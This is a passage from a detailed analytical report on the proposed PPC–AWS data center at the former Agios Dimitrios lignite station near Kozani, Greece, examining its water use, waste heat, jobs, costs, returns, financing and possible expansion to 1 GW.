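At full load, cooling would take 203,260 cubic metres of water a year. PPC would draw this from the Polyfytos reservoir on the river Aliakmonas, through the old power station's pipes and treatment plant. Another 5,250 cubic metres for staff and other uses would come from Kozani's municipal water company, according to Newmoney.

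Water usage effectiveness, the industry's usual measure, is the water a data center consumes divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. At Kozani, 203.26 million litres divided by 2,102.4 million kilowatt-hours gives 0.097 litres per kilowatt-hour. Amazon reported an average of 0.15 for its own data centers in 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated a little under 0.4 for American data centers in 2023. Unlike Amazon's measured average, the Kozani figure is a forecast, but the town's climate makes it plausible.

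A rough physical check supports it. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 203,260 cubic metres could absorb at most 138,000 MWh, less than 7% of the heat the servers would give off in a year. Outside air would have to carry away the rest, which is reasonable if the coolers stay dry for most of the year.

The volume is about what 40 hectares of irrigated maize need in a summer, and is small compared with the reservoir, which holds nearly 2 billion cubic metres when full. But the site would draw almost all its cooling water in the hottest hours, when farmers need water too, so a drought would coincide with its highest demand. If Kozani has about 1,000 hours a year above 25°C, the site would use around 200 cubic metres in each of them, or 2,400 on a day with 12 such hours.

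The consultants expect that warmer summers could raise cooling water use by almost half, to about 300,000 cubic metres a year by 2060. That would still be only 0.14 litres per kilowatt-hour.

PPC says the data center would need about 0.6% of the water that lignite operations used, according to HuffPost Greece. That implies lignite operations used about 34 million cubic metres a year. A lignite station typically consumes around 2 cubic metres per megawatt-hour, mainly in its cooling towers. Agios Dimitrios could have generated at most 14 TWh a year, so it would have needed no more than about 28 million cubic metres. PPC's baseline therefore probably includes other stations or the mines.

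Judging by its carbon emissions, the station probably generated about 2 TWh in its last full year and so consumed roughly 4 million cubic metres of water. The data center would use about 5% of that. PPC is right that the site would need far less water than lignite did, but the 0.6% figure overstates the recent improvement.

These figures also exclude water used to generate the site's electricity. A combined-cycle gas plant with a cooling tower typically consumes about 0.75 cubic metres per megawatt-hour. If Ptolemaida 5 supplied the 1.3 TWh a year that solar farms couldn't deliver on time, it would consume about a million cubic metres, five times as much as the data center's cooling would.

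### Ninety-four megawatts of lukewarm water

PPC could also sell some of the heat. The consultants calculate that the site could supply 93.91 MW of heat at its boundary, or 822,617 MWh a year, as water at about 41°C. This is 39% of the heat from the servers. Possible customers include homes, schools, health centres, greenhouses, factories and swimming pools.

One reason for the offer is the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centers above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't technically or economically feasible.

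The consultants' annual total is almost exactly 93.91 MW multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it assumes that somebody uses all of the heat in every hour. It also assumes that the servers run at full capacity. Homes need heat for roughly seven months of the year. Even if Kozani took the full 93.91 MW from the start of October to the end of April, it would use about 478,000 MWh, or 58% of the total.

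Actual use would be much lower, because demand is far smaller in October and April than in January. If a network took the full 94 MW on the coldest days but averaged half that over the season, it would use about 239,000 MWh, or 29%. Winters also vary in severity. In 2017 Kozani's municipal water company told customers that the current winter had been 40% more severe than the previous one, according to the local newspaper Proinos Logos.

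The seasonal pattern also affects revenue. InfoCom reports that the consultants value the heat at €12.34–16.45 million a year, which works out to €15–20 per megawatt-hour if all of it is sold. Selling 239,000 MWh at those prices would bring in €3.6–4.8 million. InfoCom adds that the income isn't secured, because it depends on someone building pipes and finding customers. The recovery equipment would cost €15 million, which PPC has included in the initial cost of the cooling system.

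### Why 41°C is too cool for most radiators

Older district heating networks usually send out water at 80–120°C. Radiators in older buildings need hot water to warm a room, and household hot water has to reach about 60°C to prevent the growth of *Legionella* bacteria. Hotter water also lets a pipe of a given size carry more heat. The water often returns from the buildings at 50–60°C, so water at 41°C is too cool to warm it.

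Greenhouses, swimming pools and underfloor heating can use 41°C water directly. To supply an older city heating network, the site would need heat pumps, which use electricity to move heat from cooler water to hotter water. A large heat pump raising 41°C water to about 90°C might deliver 3.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. At that ratio, the heat pumps would draw about 38 MW of electricity and turn the site's 94 MW of waste heat into about 131 MW of useful heat.

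With electricity at €90 per megawatt-hour and waste heat at €15–20, each megawatt-hour of heat delivered would cost €36–40, not counting the heat pumps and pipes. Greek law sets a similar target price, €35.40, for heat that the local networks buy once PPC's new gas-fired heat plant is running. Paris Koukoulopoulos, a PASOK member of parliament for Kozani, said in September 2026 that the actual price was more than twice the target, according to iEnergeia.gr. Heat from the data center could therefore be competitive when gas is expensive.

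On a smaller scale, an AWS data center in Tallaght, a suburb of Dublin, already gives its waste heat to a local heating network, where heat pumps raise the temperature.

### How Kozani heats its homes now

The district heating network that Agios Dimitrios used to supply covers Kozani and the nearby areas of ZEP and Nea Charavgi. In the winter of 2016–17, its heat cost 65% less than heating oil, and the municipal company estimated that customers had saved €216 million over 24 years.

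With the station closed, the municipality has had to replace that heat within a few months. In August 2026 workers were installing new boilers at the municipal company's site at Kasla, according to the local broadcaster Radio Lehovo. Koukoulopoulos said these temporary boilers would burn oil and that the municipality had asked the government to help with the extra cost. He supports keeping lignite and opposes the government's gas plan, so he has a reason to stress the plan's difficulties, but the request for aid suggests that the municipality is worried too.

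Oil is an especially awkward fuel because the 2017 contracts guaranteed customers that district heat would always cost 25% less than heating oil. If that clause still applies, the company has to buy oil, burn it with some losses and sell the heat for less than the oil would have cost its customers.

The long-term replacement is a gas-fired plant that PPC is building at Kardia, the site of another former lignite station. It would produce heat and electricity for the networks of Kozani, Ptolemaida and Amyntaio. According to Dnews, Stassis said during a visit by the prime minister in August that the €80 million plant would start in stages between October and December. Koukoulopoulos expected it to start in spring 2027 and to supply Kozani only from summer 2028. Until then, Ptolemaida will rely on the electric boilers it has used since the winter of 2021–22.

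If these dates hold, Kozani will have its new gas-fired supply a few months before the data center is due to open. The data center's heat would then compete with heat from a plant that PPC had just paid for, and PPC would be selling both. The data center's heat could still replace some of the gas, particularly if fuel prices stayed high or the government wanted lower emissions. The route is favourable because pipes already carried heat the roughly 18 kilometres from Agios Dimitrios to Kozani. But nobody has committed to building the heat pumps or connecting the data center to the network.

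Heat recovery wouldn't save much water either. Kozani would want the heat in winter, when the coolers run dry anyway.

### The jobs that lignite left behind

PPC employed about 5,500 people in Western Macedonia at its peak in 2010 and about 1,250 in September 2026. At Agios Dimitrios alone, the number fell from 420 at the start of the year to 58, according to Proto Thema's digest of a Bloomberg article. Some of these workers may have retired or moved to other PPC sites. The figures also leave out contractors and the shops and workshops that depended on PPC wages.

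Alekos Soumelidis, who is in charge of planning PPC's power plants, presented the company's estimates for its new projects to the Regional Council of Western Macedonia. The table uses his figures, as published by iefimerida.gr.

| Project | Workers at construction peak | Average during construction | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, 300 MW | 2,500 | 1,500 | 400–500 |
| Pumped storage at Kardia | 930 | 550 | Not given |
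| Pumped storage at South Field | 930 | 500 | 100 |
| Gas conversion of Ptolemaida 5 | 470–480 | 195–200 | 120 |
| Heat and power plant at Kardia | 170 | 110 | 70 |

The environmental study gives the same construction figures for the data center and estimates about 400 permanent full-time jobs, the lower end of Soumelidis's range. He expects 43% of the permanent staff to be IT technicians, 30% engineers and managers, and 17% technical operations staff. Many would work rotating shifts on site. Covering one position day and night takes about five people, so fewer than 100 of the 400 employees would be present at most hours.

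The construction jobs would help the region sooner but last only about two years. PPC told the council that preparatory works would begin in late February 2027 and the main works in May or June. It expects all its new projects in the region to need around 7,500 workers at the peak, so many would probably come from elsewhere and leave afterwards.

### Whether 400 permanent jobs is realistic

PPC's estimate works out to 1.3–1.7 jobs per megawatt of input power, which is high by the standards of large American sites. Amazon promised at least 1,000 jobs at its 2.2 GW campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, or about 0.45 per megawatt. Meta promised about 500 at a site of around 2 GW in Richland Parish, Louisiana, or 0.25 per megawatt. At those rates, the first phase at Kozani would employ 75 to 140 people.

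The gap has some innocent explanations. The American promises are minimums and may exclude contractors such as guards and cleaners, whom PPC may have counted. A smaller site also needs more staff per megawatt, because a control room or a gate needs about the same crew at a site of any size. But PPC expects 1,000–1,500 employees if the site expands to 1 GW, which is almost the same ratio as for the first phase, so its estimate seems to allow little for economies of scale. AWS would run the servers and probably hire most of the IT technicians, so its staffing plans matter more than PPC's. For the first phase, 150 to 400 jobs, including contractors, seems more realistic.

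PPC's job total for the region depends heavily on the data center expanding to 1 GW. HuffPost Greece reports at least 2,200 permanent jobs across all the projects, about 1,500 of them at a 1 GW data center. With only the first phase, the total would fall to about 1,100–1,200. Soumelidis told the council that the full programme would employ about as many people as PPC employed to run its lignite units in 2019. Much of the decline since 2010 had already happened by then, and the comparison probably leaves out the miners.

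At Kardia in August, Prime Minister Mitsotakis said he had no doubt that within a few years the region would have gained many more jobs than it lost in the move away from lignite, and better-paid ones. By PPC's own numbers, its projects can't achieve this alone. Even if all 2,200 jobs came on top of PPC's present 1,250, PPC and AWS would together employ about 3,450 people, some 2,000 fewer than PPC alone employed in 2010. Mitsotakis was also counting other companies' investments, so his forecast is still possible.

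The remaining hope is indirect employment. In April 2025, PPC estimated that each data center job creates five more in the area, Insider.gr reported. At that ratio, 400 jobs would bring 2,000 others. Studies for the American data center industry have found similar ratios, but they count suppliers and spending across the country. A data center near Kozani would get its servers from abroad, and AWS could manage the software from anywhere. Local maintenance firms, caterers and hotels would gain some business, but PPC's estimate is far too optimistic unless technology companies also move to the region.

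### What people in Kozani want from the project

Kozani's mayor, Giannis Kokkaliaris, supports the data center but doubts that the new investments will make up for the lost jobs. "Nobody says the units shouldn't close," he told Bloomberg, but he said the town needs to know exactly what comes next and the new jobs need to pay as well as the old ones.

Giannis Fasidis, president of the PPC workers' union Spartakos, said the union welcomes any investment that brings jobs, provided that PPC's employees take part in the new projects. They will find it easier to do so on the power side than in the computer halls. PPC estimates that there would be about 70–85 technical operations posts, which are the closest match to power station work. Soumelidis argued that local people could fill many of the other jobs after training. PPC is working with the University of Western Macedonia on courses and is considering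 funding a chair there.

The town is receptive because so many of its shops have closed. Athanasios Dragatsikas, president of Kozani's traders' association, said that about 650 of 1,500 had closed and that young people were leaving for Athens, Thessaloniki or other countries. Theodoros Pilalidis, who worked in PPC's mines for 33 years, said the region most needed prospects, which people couldn't yet see in their daily lives. The university's rector, Theodoros Theodoulidis, thinks the region lacks one investment large enough to change its mood.

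All these people spoke to Bloomberg before PPC announced the memorandum and almost two months before consultation on the environmental study opened, so they didn't yet have the study's figures for water or its count of 144 diesel generators. The digest in HuffPost Greece quotes no environmental group and nobody from the villages next to the station. It is good evidence that the town badly wants jobs, but much weaker evidence that people living near the site accept the project's other effects.

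Dnews lists water, land and noise as common concerns about large data centers but reports no such complaints at Kozani. PPC has a good answer on land because the site is an old lignite yard. Its answer on water is also fairly good, unless a drought forces a choice between cooling the servers and irrigating the fields.

Noise may be the harder issue. The cooling fans would run day and night, and would work hardest on hot evenings, when neighbours open their windows. Generator tests would add more noise and exhaust fumes. People who lived beside the large lignite station, which was noisy and dirty, may find the data center an improvement, but the station is already closed and they may be used to the quiet by 2028. PPC could reduce the disturbance with quieter fans, sound barriers and generator tests limited to weekday working hours, and the environmental permit could require all three.

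Construction would stay within an existing industrial area, but two years of work by up to 2,500 people would still bring lorries, dust and noise. The consultants' description of the construction footprint as zero is therefore true only of the land. PPC plans aluminium-clad buildings in matching colours, with a belt of plants around the edge of the site. It would bury the high-voltage cables to protect the view and the birds.

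### The choice of site and the environmental approval

The study examined no other specific site. The consultants call Agios Dimitrios the "de facto" choice because it is next to a 400 kV substation, its industrial land is already levelled, and the region needs investment. The power station's water and waste treatment plants also remain. Avoiding new high-voltage lines would prevent environmental damage along their route.

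These are strong reasons to choose the site over an empty field, but weaker reasons to choose it over PPC's other former power stations. Kardia also had a large lignite station and a high-voltage connection. PPC is already using that site for the heat plant, batteries and pumped storage, which may be reason enough to exclude it. A short comparison of the sites would have made this clear and given opponents less to question.

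EU rules on environmental assessment require a developer to describe the reasonable alternatives it has studied, which can include different technologies, sizes and locations. The comparison of cooling systems partly meets this requirement, so the study isn't invalid just because it doesn't consider a second site, though someone challenging the permit in court could raise the omission.

The study covers only the first phase, but PPC has left room on the plot for 1 GW. Its figures for water, noise and traffic therefore cover less than a third of the capacity that might eventually be built there.

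Public consultation opened on 11 November 2026, and neither PPC nor the authorities had announced an approval by early December. The Regional Council and other public bodies normally give their opinions first. PPC then needs the approval, which sets binding conditions for construction and operation, before it can build. To meet the late-February date it gave the council, PPC would need the approval within about 15 weeks of the start of the consultation.

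## What the project costs and what it could earn

Press estimates of the first phase's cost range from about €2 billion to €10 billion, the figure given in Euro2day's *Πώς ΔΕΗ και Amazon θα χτίσουν Data Center* (2026). The estimates differ mainly because only some include AWS's servers, which would cost far more than PPC's buildings and power equipment.

| Estimate | Reported by | What it appears to include |
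|---|---|---|
| About €1 billion | OT, November 2026 | PPC's buildings and power equipment |
| €1.2 billion | PPC, April and August 2026 | The same |
| €2.3 billion | PPC, April 2025 | PPC's share and about €1.1 billion from a partner or tenant |
| €3.5 billion | iefimerida.gr, September 2026 | PPC's €1.2 billion and €2.3 billion from others |
| Over €7 billion | Insider.gr, May 2026 | Buildings and all IT systems |
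| About €10 billion | Insider.gr and Euro2day | In Insider.gr's account, also power plants and grid works |

PPC's *Capital Raising through Share Capital Increase* (2026) puts "PPC's relevant capex" at €1.2 billion. This figure, which covers only PPC's share, is the most reliable because the company gave it to investors in a regulated filing.

The meaning of the €2.3 billion figure has changed over time. About half of it seems to have shifted from a partner's share of the buildings to the cost of the servers. In May, Insider.gr described the total as the cost of a joint venture, excluding IT systems, with PPC paying €1.2 billion and a hyperscaler the rest. After the memorandum, iEnergeia.gr's *ΔΕΗ- Amazon* gave the same total but assigned the other €1.1 billion to the equipment AWS would install. By November, OT was describing a similar sum as Amazon's investment in IT.

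The €3.5 billion figure may count PPC's €1.2 billion twice. Subtracting that amount leaves €2.3 billion, exactly the earlier total for both partners. The figure also predates the deal, as iEnergeia.gr quoted it from the Athens news agency in May. It could still be a separate estimate, because the same report priced 2 GW of data centers at €20 billion, and at that rate 300 MW would cost €3 billion.

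### What Amazon would really spend on servers

The €1 billion works out to about €4.2 million per megawatt for 240 MW of IT power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's equipment alone therefore costs roughly €30 million per megawatt, about seven times as much. At that price, filling the Kozani site with Nvidia's equipment would cost AWS about €7.2 billion.

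AWS could spend less by using Trainium, its own AI chip, but even if that halved the cost, it would still be €3.6 billion. Ordinary cloud servers would also cost more than €1 billion. For example, servers that cost €8,000 and draw 600 watts each would come to about €13 million per megawatt, or €3.2 billion for the site.

So €1 billion would equip roughly one of the four buildings with the cheaper equipment. It might be AWS's initial order, but it can't be the cost of a full site. A site full of AI servers would more realistically cost €8–10 billion, including PPC's share, so Euro2day's figure is much more plausible than the commonly quoted €2.3 billion. Replacing the servers during the lease would cost extra.

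### Whether €1.2 billion is enough for the buildings

PPC's own estimate also looks low, at €5 million per megawatt of IT power. The property company JLL put the 2025 worldwide average for building a data center, without servers, at $10.7 million (about €9 million) per megawatt. The turnover test in Greece's new law uses €10 million per megawatt. The old total of €2.3 billion would be €9.6 million per megawatt of IT power, close to both figures.

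PPC saves money by reusing land and infrastructure at Agios Dimitrios, but most of a data center's cost is electrical and cooling equipment, which PPC has to buy at the same prices as everyone else.

AWS may be paying for part of that equipment. Eurobank Equities, a Greek stockbroker, models the project as a "powered shell" built to suit the tenant, according to OT's *Eurobank Equities* (2026). In a powered shell, the landlord typically supplies the building and its electricity connection, and the tenant installs much of the cooling and backup power. Goldman Sachs assumes the same €4 million per megawatt of input power as Eurobank, and reporter.gr's *Goldman Sachs για ΔΕΗ* notes that Goldman's figure excludes cooling systems as well as IT equipment.

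PPC's plans don't fit that description very well. The company has consulted manufacturers about cooling, generators and battery systems, and in April it told investors that it would own everything except the IT systems, InfoCom reported. If PPC has to pay for all the equipment in the environmental study, there is a serious possibility that the cost will far exceed €1.2 billion.

### Rent and electricity sales

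PPC would earn money from AWS mainly by renting it buildings and selling it electricity. The rent shouldn't depend much on how heavily the servers are used, provided AWS pays for capacity rather than use. Electricity income would depend on consumption, and most of it would cover the cost of generating or buying the power.

The two could bring in similar revenue but very different profits. At full load, the site would use 2.33 TWh of electricity a year, which would sell for about €210 million at €90 per megawatt-hour, near the average wholesale price PPC gave in June. Eurobank assumes PPC would keep a net margin of €8 per megawatt-hour, or about €19 million a year.

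Sofokleous10's *ΔΕΗ–Amazon* (2026) estimates that the site would use 1.84 TWh a year if it drew an average of 70% of its 300 MW, which would reduce the margin to about €15 million. Some of that wouldn't be new profit, since PPC could sell the same electricity to other customers. The PPAs add value only if AWS pays more than those customers would, or if a long contract lets PPC borrow more cheaply for new solar and wind farms.

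InfoCom reports that PPC expects the data center to add about €170 million a year to its EBITDA by 2030, excluding any margin on the PPAs. That would be less than 4% of the €4.6 billion in group EBITDA that PPC is aiming for. In April, PPC put the total contribution of its data center business closer to €200 million. If electricity sales at Kozani accounted for the whole difference, PPC would need a margin of about €13 per megawatt-hour, well above Eurobank's assumption.

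EBITDA could be lower than PPC's estimate of €170 million for two reasons. PPC may have to bear the new local payment of €6 million a year. PPC was also already using the estimate in April, and may have made it before cutting the site's IT power from 300 MW to 240 MW. If so, and if AWS pays by the kilowatt of IT power, EBITDA would fall to €136 million.

### The return on PPC's investment

Annual EBITDA of €170 million is about 14% of the €1.2 billion investment. Over a 15-year lease, it adds up to €2.55 billion, a little more than twice the investment.

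PPC's return would be lower than 14% if the buildings had no value at the end, because part of each year's income would only be giving PPC its money back. Spread evenly over 15 years, that part is €80 million a year. The internal rate of return (IRR) takes this into account. It is the interest rate *r* at which the future income is worth exactly what PPC paid:

1,200 = 170/(1+*r*) + 170/(1+*r*)² + … + 170/(1+*r*)¹⁵

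The solution is about 11.3%. If PPC had lent €1.2 billion at that interest rate, 15 annual payments of €170 million would repay the loan in full. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time. All the results are before tax and exclude profit on electricity.

| Case | IRR |
|---|---|
| €1.2 billion cost, €170 million a year for 15 years | 11.3% |
| 25% cost overrun, to €1.5 billion | 7.5% |
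| Income starts a year late | 9.7% |
| 25% overrun and a year's delay | 6.5% |
| Earnings rise 2% a year | 13.2% |
| Second 15-year lease on the same terms | 13.9% |
| Second lease after a €600 million refit | 12.7% |

The delay case assumes that PPC has already spent the money and still gets its full 15 years of rent, only later. A 25% cost overrun would hurt PPC more than a year's delay. The drop in EBITDA to €136 million would hurt it exactly as much as the overrun, because both change the ratio of cost to income by the same amount.

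A second lease would bring in another €2.55 billion but raise the return by less than three percentage points, because PPC wouldn't receive any of that money for more than 15 years. An annual rent increase is worth almost as much, and PPC can negotiate it now.

The first case's pre-tax return of 11.3% is slightly generous because it assumes PPC pays the whole cost at once, a year before the first income. If PPC spent half the money a year earlier than that, the return would be about 10.4%. Tax at Greece's 22% corporate rate, with the cost written off evenly over the lease, would reduce the 11.3% to about 9.2%. Eurobank puts PPC's cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require, at 8%. With a flat rent and only one lease, the project would therefore create some value for shareholders, but a moderate overrun would eliminate that value.

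PPC targets an IRR of 12–14% before borrowing for data centers, according to InfoCom. To reach that at the announced cost and earnings, PPC needs rising rent, a profit on electricity or some value left in the site after 15 years. None of these is far-fetched, and Eurobank's model already includes annual rent increases.

The same presentation gave target returns of 11–14% for renewables, 8–10% for flexible power plants and 7–9% for distribution networks. By PPC's figures, the data center would earn a much higher return than a new gas plant but only a slightly higher one than a wind or solar farm. Its main advantage over wind and solar farms may be that it brings a large customer for their power.

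### How the implied rent compares with the market

Data center landlords usually quote rent per kilowatt of IT power per month. PPC's expected EBITDA of €170 million a year equals about €59 per kilowatt per month (€170 million ÷ 240,000 kW ÷ 12). The rent has to be higher, because EBITDA is what PPC would have left after operating costs such as maintenance, insurance and staff.

OT reports that Eurobank assumes a starting rent of about €80 per kilowatt per month and EBITDA of €177 million in 2030. If the rent applies to 240 MW of IT power, AWS would pay about €230 million a year, and operating costs would be about 23% of that. If it applies to the full 300 MW, AWS would pay €288 million a year, but operating costs would be almost 40% of the rent, which seems too high for a landlord whose tenant runs the computers. The lower total is therefore more likely.

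Rents elsewhere are higher. The property company CBRE put the worldwide average for blocks of 250–500 kilowatts at about $217 (just under €200) per kilowatt a month in early 2025. Tenants who take tens of megawatts pay much less, very roughly €90–130 in the main western European markets. These rents exclude electricity but normally include cooling and backup power.

AWS has good reasons to expect a discount in Kozani. It would lease the whole site for 15 years, and the site is on cheap land far from Europe's main internet hubs. But the low rent would also make sense if AWS installed some of the cooling and power equipment itself. If PPC had to build a complete data center for €2.3 billion and still earned only €170 million a year, it would barely recover its money in 15 years, with an IRR of about 1.3%. PPC wouldn't knowingly sign such a lease, so either it can put up the buildings for about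 €1.2 billion or the rent will have to rise with the construction cost.

### How PPC and AWS would divide the risk

PPC would bear the construction cost risk unless the lease lets it pass on some of those costs. This is the biggest risk in the early years because generators and transformers are in short supply.

Once the site is open, PPC would depend on one tenant. If AWS left after ten years and PPC found no other tenant, the IRR would fall from 11.3% to 6.9%. PPC would still have the land and a 300 MW grid connection. The connection might be easier to sell than the buildings because Greece has a long queue for grid connections.

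By the end of 2043 the buildings may be outdated, especially if AI racks keep drawing more power. Refitting the halls could mean replacing most of the cooling and much of the wiring. In the table, a refit costing half the original price reduces the value of a second lease by 1.2 percentage points. The refit would be well worth paying for if a tenant had already signed, but much riskier without one.

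Electricity prices could hurt PPC more quickly. Under a baseload contract matched with solar farms, PPC would have to get about 1.3 TWh a year from other sources. If that electricity cost €50 per megawatt-hour more than PPC had expected, PPC would lose €65 million that year. This is more than three times its assumed margin on all the site's electricity and over a third of the EBITDA from the lease. PPC's hydroelectric plants would give it some protection, because they earn more when market prices rise.

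AWS has far more money at stake than PPC, and would bear the risk that customers don't want the computing capacity or that new chips make its servers obsolete early. If €7.2 billion of servers last five and a half years, they lose about €1.3 billion in value each year, or €109 million a month. A month's delay after the servers had arrived would therefore cost AWS several times the €14 million of EBITDA that PPC would have to wait for. AWS would probably care more about finishing on time than about slightly higher rent, which gives PPC some bargaining power if it can credibly promise to meet the schedule.

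Goldman Sachs thinks the risk to PPC may be lower than it first appears, because a major customer would share the development risk and PPC would avoid technology and usage risk, Newsit reports. Axia–Alpha Finance, a Greek broker, also sees limited downside because PPC would build only the non-IT infrastructure, according to Reporter.gr. PPC does avoid investing in the IT equipment, which loses value fastest. But a building designed for servers has few other uses, and PPC avoids usage risk only while AWS has to pay for empty halls.

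AWS can easily afford the rent. At Eurobank's figure of €80, a year's rent would be about 0.6% of AWS's 2025 operating profit. Default is therefore the smallest of PPC's risks, as long as the parent company backs whichever subsidiary signs.

### How PPC would pay for it

In May 2026, PPC sold 228 million new shares at €18.63 each and raised €4.25 billion, or €4.12 billion after expenses. Investors had asked for €17.8 billion of shares, according to PPC's *Announcement to the investing public regarding the outcome of the combined offering* (2026). The Greek state bought 30% of the new shares for about €1.3 billion, and a company owned by funds that CVC advises bought 28% for €1.2 billion. PPC also sold €250 million of its own existing shares, which is why some reports put the total at €4.5 billion.

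Only part of this money is for the data center. PPC's *Announcement regarding (1) the admission to trading* (2026) lists "a portion of" the €1.2 billion for Kozani among several uses, alongside a €16.7 billion budget for power plants, retail and related businesses. PPC expects to fund 54% of its whole €24.2 billion investment plan from its operations, 31% from new debt and 15% from the share issue.

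At the end of September, PPC had net debt of €4.2 billion, or 1.9 times its EBITDA, according to OT. PPC's own limit is 3.5 times. If PPC borrowed the entire €1.2 billion and the data center earned nothing, the ratio would rise to about 2.4. The first phase alone can't put PPC in serious financial trouble, even with a large overrun.

However, PPC has many other things to pay for. Goldman Sachs expects PPC's net debt to reach about €11 billion in 2030, around three times EBITDA, and expects the company to spend more cash than it brings in until then. PPC could still absorb an extra €300 million at Kozani, but a bad year in its main business would make that harder.

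Eurobank assumes that debt would finance about 70% of the project. Borrowing raises the return on PPC's own money but makes that return more sensitive to mistakes. With a 15-year loan of €840 million at an illustrative 5% interest rate, PPC would pay the bank about €81 million a year and keep €89 million. On PPC's own investment of €360 million, that is an IRR of about 24%. If the project cost 25% more and PPC covered the extra €300 million itself, the IRR would drop to about 10%.

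### Analysts' valuations and the share price

Analysts like the project but differ on how to count it. A target price is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in about a year.

| Firm | Date in 2026 | Target price | Treatment of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Shortly before the memorandum | €27.00, up from €26.50 | Left out of the target |
| Axia–Alpha Finance | After the memorandum | €29.10, up from €25.40 | One of several new investments in its updated model |
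| Jefferies | 30 October | €26.50 | Named as a growth opportunity |
| Eurobank Equities | 19 November | €25.20, up from €23.00 | Adds €1.40 for the first phase |

The Jefferies figures come from Euro2day's *Σύσταση «αγορά» και τιμή-στόχος €26,5 για ΔΕΗ από Jefferies* (2026). All four firms, or banks in the same groups, helped sell PPC's new shares in May, so none is disinterested, though their forecasts may still be right.

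Eurobank's valuation is the most detailed. The bank estimates an internal rate of return of about 12% from the lease, plus another percentage point from electricity. It puts the project's net present value at €860 million, which is today's value of the future income, discounted at the 8% cost of capital it uses, minus the investment.

This value is hard to reach with one lease. An investment of €1.2 billion that returned 13% over 15 years and then became worthless would have a net present value of only about €400 million. Eurobank must be counting substantial income after 2043 or a high resale value for the site. Goldman Sachs seems to make a similar assumption. Newsit reports that Goldman divides the return by the cost of capital and gets about 1.5, a shortcut that works only if the return lasts indefinitely. So perhaps half of Eurobank's €1.40 a share depends on what happens after the lease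 ends, and AWS hasn't yet signed that lease.

Newmoney points out that Eurobank has added the €1.40 to its target but left the data center out of its EBITDA forecasts. The bank forecasts group EBITDA of €3.6 billion for 2030, €1 billion below PPC's goal, because it doubts that PPC can build everything so quickly.

PPC's shares fell 5%, from €23.80 when Goldman Sachs published its report to €22.62 at the close on 18 November. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors disliked the deal, because they had known about the plan since 2025 and were expecting a hyperscaler to sign, so much of the value may already have been in the price. Profit margins on PPC's sales to homes and businesses also came under pressure during the autumn. The fall took about €700 million off PPC's market value, nearly as much as Eurobank estimates the whole first phase is worth, so ordinary movements in the share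 price could easily hide the data center's effect on it.

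## The option to expand to 1 GW

PPC's €1.2 billion budget and Eurobank's estimate of €1.40 a share cover only the first 300 MW. The site could later grow to 1 GW. AWS has first claim on the other 700 MW until the end of May 2027, after which PPC may offer it to other companies.

### What AWS's first claim means

George Stassis described the arrangement for expansion to analysts in November, and journalists used different terms for it. Oikonomikos Tachydromos calls it a right of first choice, Newmoney an option, and iefimerida.gr an option to negotiate exclusively.

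A true option would give AWS the most power, because AWS could demand the extra capacity on terms fixed in advance, and PPC would have to build it even if costs had risen or a rival had offered more. Under a period of exclusive talks, PPC couldn't negotiate with anyone else before June, but it could turn down an offer it thought too low. "Right of first choice" has no settled legal meaning and could mean either of these or a right to match a rival's offer.

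PPC's description of the expansion best fits exclusive talks. Its September release, as quoted by Capital, makes the expansion subject to mutual agreement, market conditions and further definitive agreements, whereas the holder of a true option doesn't need the other side to agree again. An option also needs a price, and the companies haven't yet settled the rent for the first phase, although the unpublished memorandum could contain a pricing formula.

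Exclusivity constrains PPC little, because it lasts eight and a half months and PPC is busy with the first phase for most of that time. AWS can wait to see the grid connection terms before it decides. After May it would have to compete for the expansion, but the published accounts of its claim don't suggest that it would have to drop out.

The deadline at the end of May 2027 is tight. iefimerida.gr expects the talks on the expansion to follow the signing of the first-phase contracts, due in the first quarter of 2027. If the companies sign at the end of March, they will have two months left, so a second memorandum or an extension seems more likely than a finished lease by the deadline. Newsbomb reports that Stassis expects to discuss the expansion in the second half of 2027, after the deadline, while Newmoney places the final investment decision in the first half. Stassis sounded optimistic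 that AWS would expand, according to iEnergeia.gr.

### The route to a grid connection in 2031

If AWS proceeds, PPC could start developing the second phase in autumn 2027 and connect it to the grid in 2031, according to *На месте угольной электростанции в Греции построят дата-центр Amazon на 300 МВт*.

The grid probably explains the long wait, since the environmental study allows only about two years to build the first four buildings. PPC would need to file a new connection application. If Parliament kept the draft law's rule that half of a substation's capacity must be free, the Agios Dimitrios substation would need a capacity of at least 2 GW to serve the whole site, more than the old power station ever sent out. PPC would therefore probably have to build another substation.

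The 45-hectare plot has room for 1 GW, but the fit would be tight. The first phase covers about 11 hectares, so 1 GW at the same density would cover 37, with about 13 buildings instead of four. Denser racks or taller buildings would save space. Newmoney reports that the design already reserves corridors and margins for 1 GW, and that PPC could add prefabricated units without shutting down the buildings in use. PPC would need a new environmental approval.

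### What 1 GW would mean for Greece's electricity

The table scales up the first phase, assuming that later buildings resemble the first four and that every server runs at full load.

| | 300 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 240 MW | 800 MW |
| Electricity use per year | 2.33 TWh | 7.8 TWh |
| Share of Greek annual demand | 4–5% | 13–17% |
| Share of Greek peak demand | 3% | 10% |
| Solar capacity to match a year's use | 1,455 MW | 4,850 MW |
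| Cooling water per year | 203,000 m³ | 678,000 m³ |

At 1 GW, the Greek site would use more electricity in a year than all the data centers in Ireland used in 2024. Those data centers used about 7 TWh, or 22% of the country's metered electricity, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The Irish government and grid operator have spent years arguing over how to limit that load.

PPC's current plans for Western Macedonia are too small for a 1 GW data center. To meet the law's 60% rule with solar power alone, PPC would need about 2,900 MW of new panels. iEnergeia.gr reports that PPC has just over 3 GW of renewable and storage projects under way in the region, so the data center would take nearly all of their output.

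Supplying the site at night would be harder still, because it would draw an average of 886 MW, about twice the full output of the converted gas unit at Ptolemaida 5. PPC's planned 860 MW of storage, if all of it were built and could run for four hours, would cover about a third of the site's use on a 12-hour night. If the site expanded to 1 GW, PPC could keep Stassis's promise about electricity bills only by building several more power plants in time.

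### What the cost estimates cover

| Estimate | Source | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| €5.4 billion | PPC, 2025 | Buildings and equipment for the additional 700 MW |
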